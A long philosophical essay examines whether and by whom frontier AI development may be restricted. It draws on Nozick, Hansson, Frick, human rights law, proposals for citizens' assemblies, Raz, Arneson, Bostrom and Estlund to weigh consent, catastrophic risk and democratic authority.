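Nozick defends banning some risky acts in "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks why people shouldn't be free to cross it as long as they pay for the damage afterwards. One reason is that people would fear assault even if they were certain of full compensation, and those who were never assaulted would get nothing for their fear. Some injuries also can't be compensated, and a person who takes a risk may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

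Nozick also rejected the opposite rule, which would forbid every crossing without the victim's prior consent. That rule would make people liable to punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, and sometimes finding and asking everyone would cost more than a very useful act is worth. In such cases he was willing to consider letting people act first and compensate the victims afterward, but not if people would fear the act even with compensation.

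An AI company that might cause a catastrophe does badly by these standards. It can't ask 8.2 billion people for their agreement, but that excuses it only for harms it could pay for afterwards. Nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction, and damages for an epidemic that killed a million people could bankrupt even a very large company. So making AI companies liable for whatever harm they do might work well for smaller accidents, but it would not be enough for catastrophes.

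The harder problem is how small a risk has to be before imposing it is permissible. Nozick considered a threshold for expected harm, above which an act would violate a person's rights. But many people who believe in natural rights think that stealing a penny violates those rights. That would put the threshold at a penny's worth of harm, and almost any chance of killing someone would exceed it. He also noticed that trains and mines can endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette played with a gun that has enough chambers. A society might allow the trains and ban the game because the trains are valuable enough to justify the risk.

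AI companies and their critics will disagree about whether AI development is more like building a railway or playing roulette. Nozick acknowledged that without a government nobody would be entitled to decide who is right. The rest of his argument is meant to show how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this part fails at every step. If so, a libertarian has no obvious reason to let officials decide, although people would still have the right to defend themselves against a company that really was endangering them.

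Small risks can also add up. Nozick observed that people may not worry about one slightly risky act but may reasonably fear many of them, even if a different person does each one. He thought this was a reason to limit the total, but that banning every such act would be stricter than necessary. With AI, this could mean restricting a company whose model would be safe enough if it were the only one. The company could reasonably complain that it had done nothing worse than its competitors. A tax on training compute or a shared cap would at least spread the burden among the companies, though Nozick noted that any such scheme needs a central body to run it.

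Nozick thought that people who ban a risky act for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. In his example, others forbid an epileptic to drive, though he might never have had an accident. Because almost everyone drives, the ban puts him at a real disadvantage. The people who gain from it owe him enough to remove that disadvantage, perhaps by helping him pay for taxis, but this may be less than the full value of what he lost. Nozick did not extend this requirement to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers or to a firm with an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, because these activities are not a normal part of people's lives.

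Training a frontier model is much more like the manufacturing process than like driving, so on Nozick's principle a government that stopped a dangerous training run would probably owe the company nothing, even if the company's shares collapsed. But many people rely on ordinary computing, so if a government set its compute threshold so low that a small clinic could no longer run its own diagnostic software, the clinic would have a good claim to compensation.

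### Why people may still drive

If nobody may endanger others without their consent, it seems that nobody may drive, since every car journey puts strangers at some risk and no driver asks them first. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, by the estimate of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. A rule that forbade driving and electricity would be absurd, and defenders of AI companies can fairly ask why it should apply only to those companies.

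The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override it. In a 2003 article, *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving usually meets this condition. A driver endangers other people and they endanger him, but nearly all of them benefit from roads, including those who don't drive but buy food delivered by lorry.

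Frontier AI probably doesn't meet Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi doesn't impose any comparable risk on the engineers in San Francisco, and most of the profits go to people she will never meet. She might still benefit greatly if AI led to a malaria vaccine that worked much better than today's. Whether AI met the condition would then depend on whether she was likely to get the vaccine, and on whether the companies could have produced it with less danger. AI designed only to find vaccines would probably meet the condition more easily than a race to build superintelligence.

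In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick starts from contractualism, the view that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. He argues that the justification should look at people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. One of his main examples is choosing a vaccine for a large group of children. The vaccine that gives each child the best prospects may also be almost certain to leave some of them dead. Frick thinks choosing it can still be right, because beforehand it was the best choice for every child.

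Driving passes this test if it improves everyone's prospects, but people's prospects from AI differ widely. A 1 per cent chance of extinction takes about eight months off the expected life of a child with 70 years ahead of her, and about 18 days off that of a sick old man with five years left. An earlier cure might easily be worth 18 days to him, while the child could do better by waiting. Under Frick's approach, the old man's gain doesn't simply cancel the child's loss, so a company would have to justify the gamble to her as well. How to weigh the deaths that delay would cause is a separate and difficult question.

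Hansson and Frick both give good reasons to treat a training run that could cause a catastrophe differently from a drive to the shops. But neither says that drivers need the consent of the people they endanger. Both permit everyday risks by appealing to fairness or to each person's prospects instead of actual consent, and an AI company could in principle meet these standards without asking anyone.

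Häggström runs into the same problem when he discusses consent. He at first finds it plausible that Altman, like a doctor, needs Häggström's informed consent before risking his life. But if everyone had a veto, large engineering projects would be impossible and technological progress would stop. He cites Hansson's objection that anything less than a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit projects on this scale. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That is reasonable, but voters who lose such an election bear the same risk as the winners without having consented to it.

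### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that danger to others both permits and obliges governments to restrict AI. International human rights law protects the right to life, and courts have held that states must protect people from private companies and even natural disasters, as well as refrain from killing people themselves. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The duty requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities.

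Nobody has proved that AI could kill everyone. Druzin and colleagues answer this objection with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this principle has become part of the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. In a case Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead.

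This argument is serious, but it goes further than the existing cases. The Committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. In the waste-site case, Turkish officials had an expert report warning them of an explosion, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether the danger is real. The legal scholar John McGinnis has objected that regulation would give up AI's certain benefits to guard against speculative existential risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

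They also recognise a weaker reading, on which precaution allows states to restrict a possible danger but doesn't require them to. That would be enough to defeat a developer's veto. The stronger reading matters more when a government would rather do nothing, but it has practical limits. Human rights law does not directly bind companies, and it lets states choose how to protect life, so a government might satisfy it with audits and licences instead of a ban. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, ratified the treaty in 1992 but declared that people cannot enforce its main articles in American courts without further legislation.

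If the duty exists, a government owes it to everyone whose life is at stake, including people in other countries. It would have to act against a real danger even if every AI company objected, and even if most of its own voters wanted faster AI and were happy to take the risk.

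## The case that the affected public must decide

If society may stop a developer who endangers others, someone must decide how much danger is too much. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but that estimate doesn't settle whether an earlier cure for cancer is worth the risk. The answer depends on what people value and fear, and their own lives are at stake. Defenders of the third position conclude that the affected public should decide, not companies or officials alone.

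This conclusion rests on the all-affected principle. Suppose a country dams a river that flows into its neighbour, and farmers downstream lose their water. The dam's builders have not ordered the farmers to do anything, so the all-subjected principle would give the farmers no say, but most people would think they deserve one. Frontier AI is similar, since a company in San Francisco gives no orders to a farmer in Malawi but may still put her life at risk.

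Taken literally, the all-affected principle gives far too many people a say. Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. A defender can answer that none of the men had a right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed. That is a good answer, but it would give the public a much weaker say over a chatbot they merely dislike than over a training run that might cause a catastrophe.

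### Why not companies or governments alone

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI and offered a plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development can favour the leading company, because it makes it harder for rivals to catch up. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, even if Amodei is sincere and the limit he proposes is a good one.

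Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, has said he would rather let the current companies define reasonable boundaries. A commentary from Democracy Without Borders responds that this leaves too much power with people whose profits may conflict with humanity's welfare. It recommends supplementing or replacing OpenAI's appointed board with a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and then make a recommendation or decision.

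Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and the philosopher John Tasioulas don't want to leave AI to governments either. In *We need to democratize AI*, they complain that governments are slow and always catching up. That complaint is weak, because the citizens' assemblies they support aren't fast either. A better reason is that officials answer to too few of the people at risk. The farmer in Malawi can't vote in American elections, and Chinese citizens can't vote their own government out. Even Americans choose between candidates who also differ on taxes and immigration, so an election result is little evidence of what voters think about training runs.

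According to the summary of her interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore thinks elected officials, technical experts and companies should not decide *solely* among themselves what AI is for. On this view, Congress could still write the law, provided the public has had a real part in deciding what the law is meant to achieve.

### A ban that only the public can lift

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group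 ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its announcement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

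Under this wording, lifting the ban requires strong public support, but the signatories do not specify what support a government needs to impose it. Suppose two countries are both evenly split on a ban, and only one has passed it. That country will keep its ban, while the other may never get one, even though public opinion is the same in both.

One reasonable defence of treating the two decisions differently is that a legislature can repeal a ban, while nobody may be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. But some of the harm a ban does is permanent too. Patients who die while a ban delays their treatment belong to the affected public as much as anyone else, so someone who takes the all-affected principle seriously should want to ask them before the ban starts.

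The signatories could reply that the public already supports the ban. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement. If a favourable poll counts as buy-in, then imposing the ban passes the test the statement sets for lifting it. Giving the ban an end date could also repair the statement. Congress could impose it by an ordinary vote for, say, three years, after which it would lapse unless the public renewed it. Supporters of the ban might not like this, because a well-funded advertising campaign could then end it by persuading the public not to renew it.

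The statement also leaves only part of the decision to the public. Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would stay if 90 per cent of humanity wanted superintelligence but scientists were still divided about its safety. This is sensible, because voters can't tell whether a method for controlling a superintelligence works. But it means the public can block superintelligence and can't approve it on its own. The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has bought in.

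### An assembly for the whole world

The Sanders–Casar bill, which reached Congress on 23 September 2026, would leave the decision to American legislators and officials. On the same day, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier companies and national governments.

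Choosing members by lot is attractive here because nobody can buy a seat or has to please donors to keep one. Landemore and Tang had already made the case for it with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). They placed it in a worldwide tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and East African barazas.

If a world assembly allocated 1,000 seats by population, about 180 members would come from India, 170 from China and only 40 or so from the United States. Malawi would have two or three. Most members would live in countries with no frontier AI company. The all-affected principle implies this result, though the US Senate seems unlikely to welcome it.

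The assembly would consider the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, so evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds won't reassure a rival, and they want a witness that every side can believe.

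They don't propose to coerce anyone. They think companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, and that a credible assembly would help create that trust. A company that ignored the assembly would therefore break no law. The assembly's decision would become a restriction in the strict sense only if a legislature enacted it or the companies signed a contract to follow it.

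Landemore had set out a more detailed plan the month before in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would start with a consultation run through chatbots, which could ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

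Landemore compares the force of the result to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and a state that flouted it would damage its reputation. States that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. She admits that many governments violate the Declaration daily. The Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and a company could finish many training runs in that time.

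Landemore openly acknowledges that it is awkward for AI companies to run the first stage of her plan. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent. She also concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. However, if a bad first draft lets somebody build a system that nobody can control, later generations may not have the chance to correct it.

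Some supporters of assemblies doubt that a global one would achieve much. DemocracyNext points to the 2022 Global Citizens' Assembly on Climate, whose declaration included seven single-sentence statements, one of them affirming the Paris Agreement. An equally general declaration on AI would not help a regulator decide whether a particular training run could start.

A national body could be more specific. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of training, and select three constitutions for AI models. The council would have less power than those who draft the candidate constitutions, some of which would come from the frontier companies, because it could only choose among them. *Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2024 paper, offers milestones for judging how far an organisation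 has moved towards democratic decisions, and its "Democracy Levels" framework would be a useful check on schemes like this one.

The size of the sample also matters. Suppose 55 per cent of the public opposes a training run. If organisers draw 1,000 people at random, a majority of them will almost certainly oppose it. If they draw 100, there is nearly a one in five chance of a tie or a majority in favour. In practice the sample is never purely random, because people can decline the invitation, and those who accept are probably more interested in politics than those who decline.

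Even a perfect sample would not amount to everyone's consent. Out of 8.2 billion people, 1,000 would have taken part and the rest would have agreed to nothing. A fair lottery for seats does not give anyone permission to risk the lives of those who weren't drawn, even if, as Landemore can say, each person had an equal chance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related suggestion that researchers should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour, and less to temporary groups chosen by lot.

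### What ordinary people can judge

Whether an assembly would decide well depends on what it has to decide. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) separates tasks that people often lump together. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. They are badly suited to working out why a model has just malfunctioned, because this takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details might be dangerous to share.

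In an emergency, Xiyue would let officials act within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand. For example, an assembly could decide that officials may shut down a data centre for two weeks without asking anyone. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had kept within the limits.

This division of labour is sensible, but if the assembly only sets the tolerable risk and experts then estimate the actual risk, the experts will in effect make the decision. People disagree about frontier AI largely because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Nearly everyone would reject a 10 per cent chance of extinction and accept a one-in-a-trillion chance.

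Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers some evidence that ordinary people can do more than this. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a new germ might escape, while others thought the danger was negligible. That July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

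The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The board spent months questioning scientists from both sides, and in January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal safety guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council made these rules binding in February. No epidemic followed, and Cambridge became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology.

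The board had to assess a technical danger that scientists disagreed about, and it seems to have done so competently, rather than simply choosing a midpoint between the two sides or banning what frightened it. But this is only one case, and the board's members were not chosen by lottery. The researchers also had less at stake, because they could have done the same experiments in another city.

The order of events in Cambridge also resembles what the signatories of the 2025 statement want. Elected councillors obtained a pause without first finding out what an informed public would say, and a group of citizens then considered whether the research should resume. Unlike the signatories, Cambridge had a specific board to answer the question and a deadline for its answer.

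Human gene editing shows what can happen without such a board. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China convened a summit in Washington, where participants discussed editing embryos in ways that children would inherit. The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique clinically until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

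Nobody set up a procedure for finding out whether society agreed. In 2017 the American academies reported that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, and they stressed continuing public participation instead of prior consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The condition may have strengthened the norm he broke, but he was punished under Chinese law, and a prison sentence after the fact would do little good if the experiment had created a superintelligence.

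### Whether using a chatbot is consent

A defender of the companies might say that the public has already agreed by using their products. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, and nobody forced them to sign up. On this view, people who warn about AI but still use it have shown what they really want.

But people who use a product haven't agreed to everything its maker does next. Someone who buys a car hasn't accepted the risk of whatever the manufacturer tests. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to correct their grammar has agreed, at most, to a tool that corrects grammar, and can welcome that tool while opposing the creation of a superintelligence.

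People may also use AI because they are under pressure to. Suppose a translator's competitors all use AI and have cut their prices. She may wish nobody had invented it but use it anyway, because if she alone gave it up, she would lose her business and prices would stay low. Her use shows that she would rather have AI than be the only translator without it, but not that she prefers a world with AI to one without it.

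David Hume made a similar objection to Locke's idea of tacit consent in 1748. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can hardly be said to accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. A chatbot user is in one way worse off, since AI still affects her after she deletes the app. Most of the world's people don't use ChatGPT, and a billion users can't consent on their behalf.

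Widespread use is good evidence that people find today's AI worth having. Anyone who proposes to restrict existing chatbots has to count the loss to users, who are also part of the affected public.

### What a majority may forbid

Andy Masley, who blogs about AI, worries about these people. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control of the government without forcing one way of life on each other, from what he calls homogenizing democracy, in which the majority's values govern everything.

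Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on every building, they will probably lose, because most voters think the mosque would teach a false religion. He then imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest don't care about, and he thinks that obviously isn't enough reason to ban it. He also objects to people who say that "no one" wants AI when about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily.

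This is a strong argument against letting the public vote on whether chatbots or data centres may exist, but a much weaker one against giving the public a say over superintelligence, and Masley doesn't use it that way. The Catholics have no claim to a vote on the mosque because it endangers nobody. Masley thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI that imposes "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for".

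However, a majority can describe almost anything it dislikes as a danger. Masley thinks this has already happened with data centres, and he finds many of the stories about them ruining water supplies false. A constitution could guard against this by letting the public decide only on risks of death or serious injury for which there is credible evidence. But a court or an agency would then have to judge the evidence, which again moves part of the decision away from the public.

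Masley also doubts that people who want AI to reflect the public's values have thought about what those values are. He quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an outside ethics board that Google set up. Its nine members included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Suleyman, campaigners objected to her views on transgender people, several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. A world assembly would include many people whose views Google's engineers would find more offensive than hers. If Landemore's global constitution reflected humanity, it might be far more religious and conservative than many supporters of democratic AI would like, and they would have to accept it anyway.

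Supporters of this view would also have to accept a vote for faster AI development. An assembly might hear all the evidence and decide that the chance of ending malaria and cancer was worth a 1 per cent risk to everyone. Anyone who would still demand a ban after that vote doesn't believe that the public must decide.

### Whether existing institutions are enough

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) objects more generally to calls to give a wider public a larger part in decisions about AI at every stage, from design to use. He argues that this demand rests on weak grounds, and that wider participation would take a lot of resources and duplicate what existing institutions do. He thinks it would be better to make those institutions more democratic.

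Governments need democratic approval because they force people to obey. A company that designs a chatbot forces nobody, so it is unclear why its design should need the public's approval. This argument again relies on the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people who are coerced. The principle is uncomfortable for campaigners because a restriction coerces developers, who would then have a claim to a say in it, though only as individual voters among millions and without a veto.

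The argument is convincing for most decisions about AI. Choosing how a spreadsheet program suggests formulas doesn't require a citizens' assembly. The argument is less convincing for a training run that could kill people who never dealt with the company. They can't opt out of that risk any more than they can opt out of a law, and it might harm them more than most laws do. Himmelreich was also writing about participation in AI governance in general, in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Someone could agree with nearly all of his paper and still think that whether to build a superintelligence is a rare exception.

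His preference for existing institutions is harder to answer. Legislatures already have staff, legal powers and voters who can remove their members, and a new assembly would start with none of these. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. But even if they are right, that doesn't show that an assembly would do better than Congress. For Americans, it might be enough for an assembly to advise Congress in public, so that members who rejected its advice had to explain why. That wouldn't help the farmer in Malawi, who has no representative in Congress.

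### How long it would take

Assemblies are slow. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which drew up proposals for cutting emissions, sat from October 2019 to June 2020. Frontier companies can release several models in that time, so an assembly that began by studying the latest model might reach its decision after people had stopped using it.

Landemore accepts this. Given a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible. She proposes the chatbot consultation only because she thinks there may not be enough time, and the slower stages could correct it later. Xiyue's idea of setting bounds in advance also helps, since an assembly can say how much risk it will tolerate without knowing which model comes next.

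A pause would also give an assembly time to deliberate, as it did in Cambridge. But if the pause itself needs the public's considered agreement, it will come too late to be useful. A defender of the public's right to decide therefore has to let another body, most plausibly an elected legislature, impose the pause first, and should insist on a fixed date by which the public will decide.

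## The case that a sound restriction needs no one's support

If a legislature pauses AI development before the public has had time to deliberate, it acts for a while without the public's considered support. Defenders of the fourth position see no problem with this, because they think a restriction is legitimate and binding if it protects people better than the alternatives would, whether or not anyone supports it. Support still matters to them, because a popular rule is easier to enforce and widespread opposition may be a sign that a rule is bad.

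### An authority that serves its subjects

The most influential basis for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authorities should help people act on reasons they already have. A walker crossing a glacier, for example, already has a reason not to fall into a crevasse. If she will avoid crevasses more reliably by obeying a mountain guide than by trusting her own judgement, the guide passes Raz's main test, the normal justification thesis, whether or not she ever agreed to obey him. People also have moral reasons, such as a reason not to kill strangers, so an authority can pass the test by protecting people other than those it commands.

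Suppose Congress sets up an agency that caps training compute. The argument's first condition is that the cap must serve reasons a company's managers have before the agency gives any orders, such as their strong reason not to help cause an epidemic. A cap that only protected the leading company's share price would fail this condition, because the company's rivals have no reason to protect that price.

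The company must also do better by obeying than by deciding for itself. It might, since the agency could see incident reports from every company and would have no financial stake. But even a company with better judgement than the agency may need the cap. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, explains why with invented numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He imagines a race between two countries, but the numbers work equally well for two companies. If a company builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If its rival does, the chance is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. When the rival is rushing, the company lowers the risk from 60 per cent to 50 by rushing too, but when the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50. Both therefore have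 reason to want a cap that binds them both, and neither can get the same result alone.

Raz thinks that some choices, such as whom to marry, are more important to make for oneself than to make well. The size of a training run is hardly one of them. If the cap passes this test too, it replaces the company's own assessment. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the loser can't reopen it by repeating arguments the arbitrator has already weighed. Likewise, feeling unusually confident about its next model wouldn't entitle the company to exceed the cap.

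Raz accepted that a government may have authority over some people and not others. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to its authority on drug safety, and an AI company with an excellent safety team will want the same exemption. Coke (2018), a master's thesis that finds Raz's theory a good alternative to consent, worries that the theory may justify obeying selectively. Part of the answer is that expertise doesn't help a company stop its rivals in the race. But if an important rival is outside the cap, the expert company may do better by ignoring the cap.

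Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani explains this as an ability to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy, and criticises Raz's theory on this ground in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If nobody can tell whether the agency judges AI risk better than the companies do, it seems to lack authority over them under Raz's theory, even if it is right.

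Raz's test may also be too easy for rulers to pass. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A rational and expert dictator could pass it. If the head of an AI company judged these risks better than anyone else, Raz's main test would seem to let him set the cap for everybody.

### Judging governments by their results

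The philosopher Richard Arneson avoids some of this trouble by judging whole systems of government instead of single orders. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them". Arneson takes much the same view of political power, and holds that nobody has a basic right to a share of it. In a *Debate* article, he argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

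To apply this to a training cap, one would first list the feasible ways of setting it. Congress could vote on each cap, an agency could decide, or the companies could decide for themselves. One would then estimate how well each arrangement would do over many years, allowing for caps so low that they delay medicines, caps so high that they prevent nothing, and officials who use their new powers against political opponents. Whichever arrangement does best has the right to set the cap, and its decisions are legitimate even when most voters dislike them and they turn out to be mistakes.

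By the same reasoning, a general who seized power and decreed a perfect cap would not be a legitimate ruler, because military governments tend to do badly over time. An AI agency could work like a central bank. Many democracies let central bankers raise interest rates against voters' wishes, for roughly Arneson's reasons, while legislatures keep the power to change the banks' mandate.

Economists have decades of evidence about independent central banks, but nobody has any about agencies that cap AI training. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which arrangement would do best. Even if Arneson's standard is right, it may be of little help to a legislator who has to vote next month.

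### When prevention needs extraordinary powers

Some dangers might justify much more than a cap. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would have wanted to use one, and no threat of punishment would have deterred everyone.

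Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual who breaks the law, and the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

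The powers Bostrom thinks governments would need depend on the technology. Civilisation might survive without drastic measures if five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear weapon in a year, but probably not if the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions. In that case, governments would need to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who started work on one. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and officials review what it finds. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's GDP.

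Other technologies would give a few powerful states or companies strong incentives to do something disastrous. Bostrom's remedy for these is global governance strong enough to make those states or companies cooperate. In an endnote he puts a race to superintelligence in this category, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. So his argument doesn't imply that controlling today's frontier AI requires a camera around every neck. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, which supports a ban, likewise argues that a ban today need not be very invasive, because cutting-edge AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips. It adds that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years. Stopping it then could require something much closer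 to Bostrom's tags.

Bostrom claims little in this paper that would support a right to restrict AI. He doesn't assert that the hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. He designed his preventive policing for acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and training a frontier model is not such an act. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose control on everyone else, and that it need not use "only fully legitimate means". This describes what might work in an emergency, but it doesn't show that anyone would have the right to do it.

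Bostrom worries that governments may get only hours or days of warning, so they might have to build a surveillance system before they know they need it. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use the system against its citizens. He replies that a system built carefully in a calm period might be safer than one built in a panic. That may be true, but governments could use the same argument to justify almost any new power.

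### Being right and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund's objection applies even when the person who wants to impose a restriction is right. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at knowing which, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he developed the argument in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008).

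Estlund thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious ones. A claim to expertise usually fails this test, because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are or suspect them of having biases nobody has noticed. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that sell them, and some of the people most worried about those models have built careers on the worry, so a voter could reasonably distrust both groups.

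In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is right that numbers alone don't make a decision wise, but Estlund doesn't rely on them alone. He thinks democracy has authority because, among the procedures that no reasonable person could reject, it is the best at reaching good decisions. A defendant has to accept a jury's verdict for a similar reason, even if the jury is mistaken.

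Estlund's argument therefore rules out a cap imposed by five scientists who happen to be right, or by one company far ahead of the others. It doesn't rule out a cap that Congress passes after listening to the same scientists, and it doesn't give developers a veto.

Estlund also holds the unusual view that refusing consent doesn't release people from an authority they would be wrong to refuse. If a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and he would be wrong to refuse her authority, he is bound by it even if he refuses. This differs from ordinary hypothetical consent because it depends on what he ought to agree to rather than what he would agree to. On this view, a company that wrongly refused a cap on a really dangerous system would still be bound by it.

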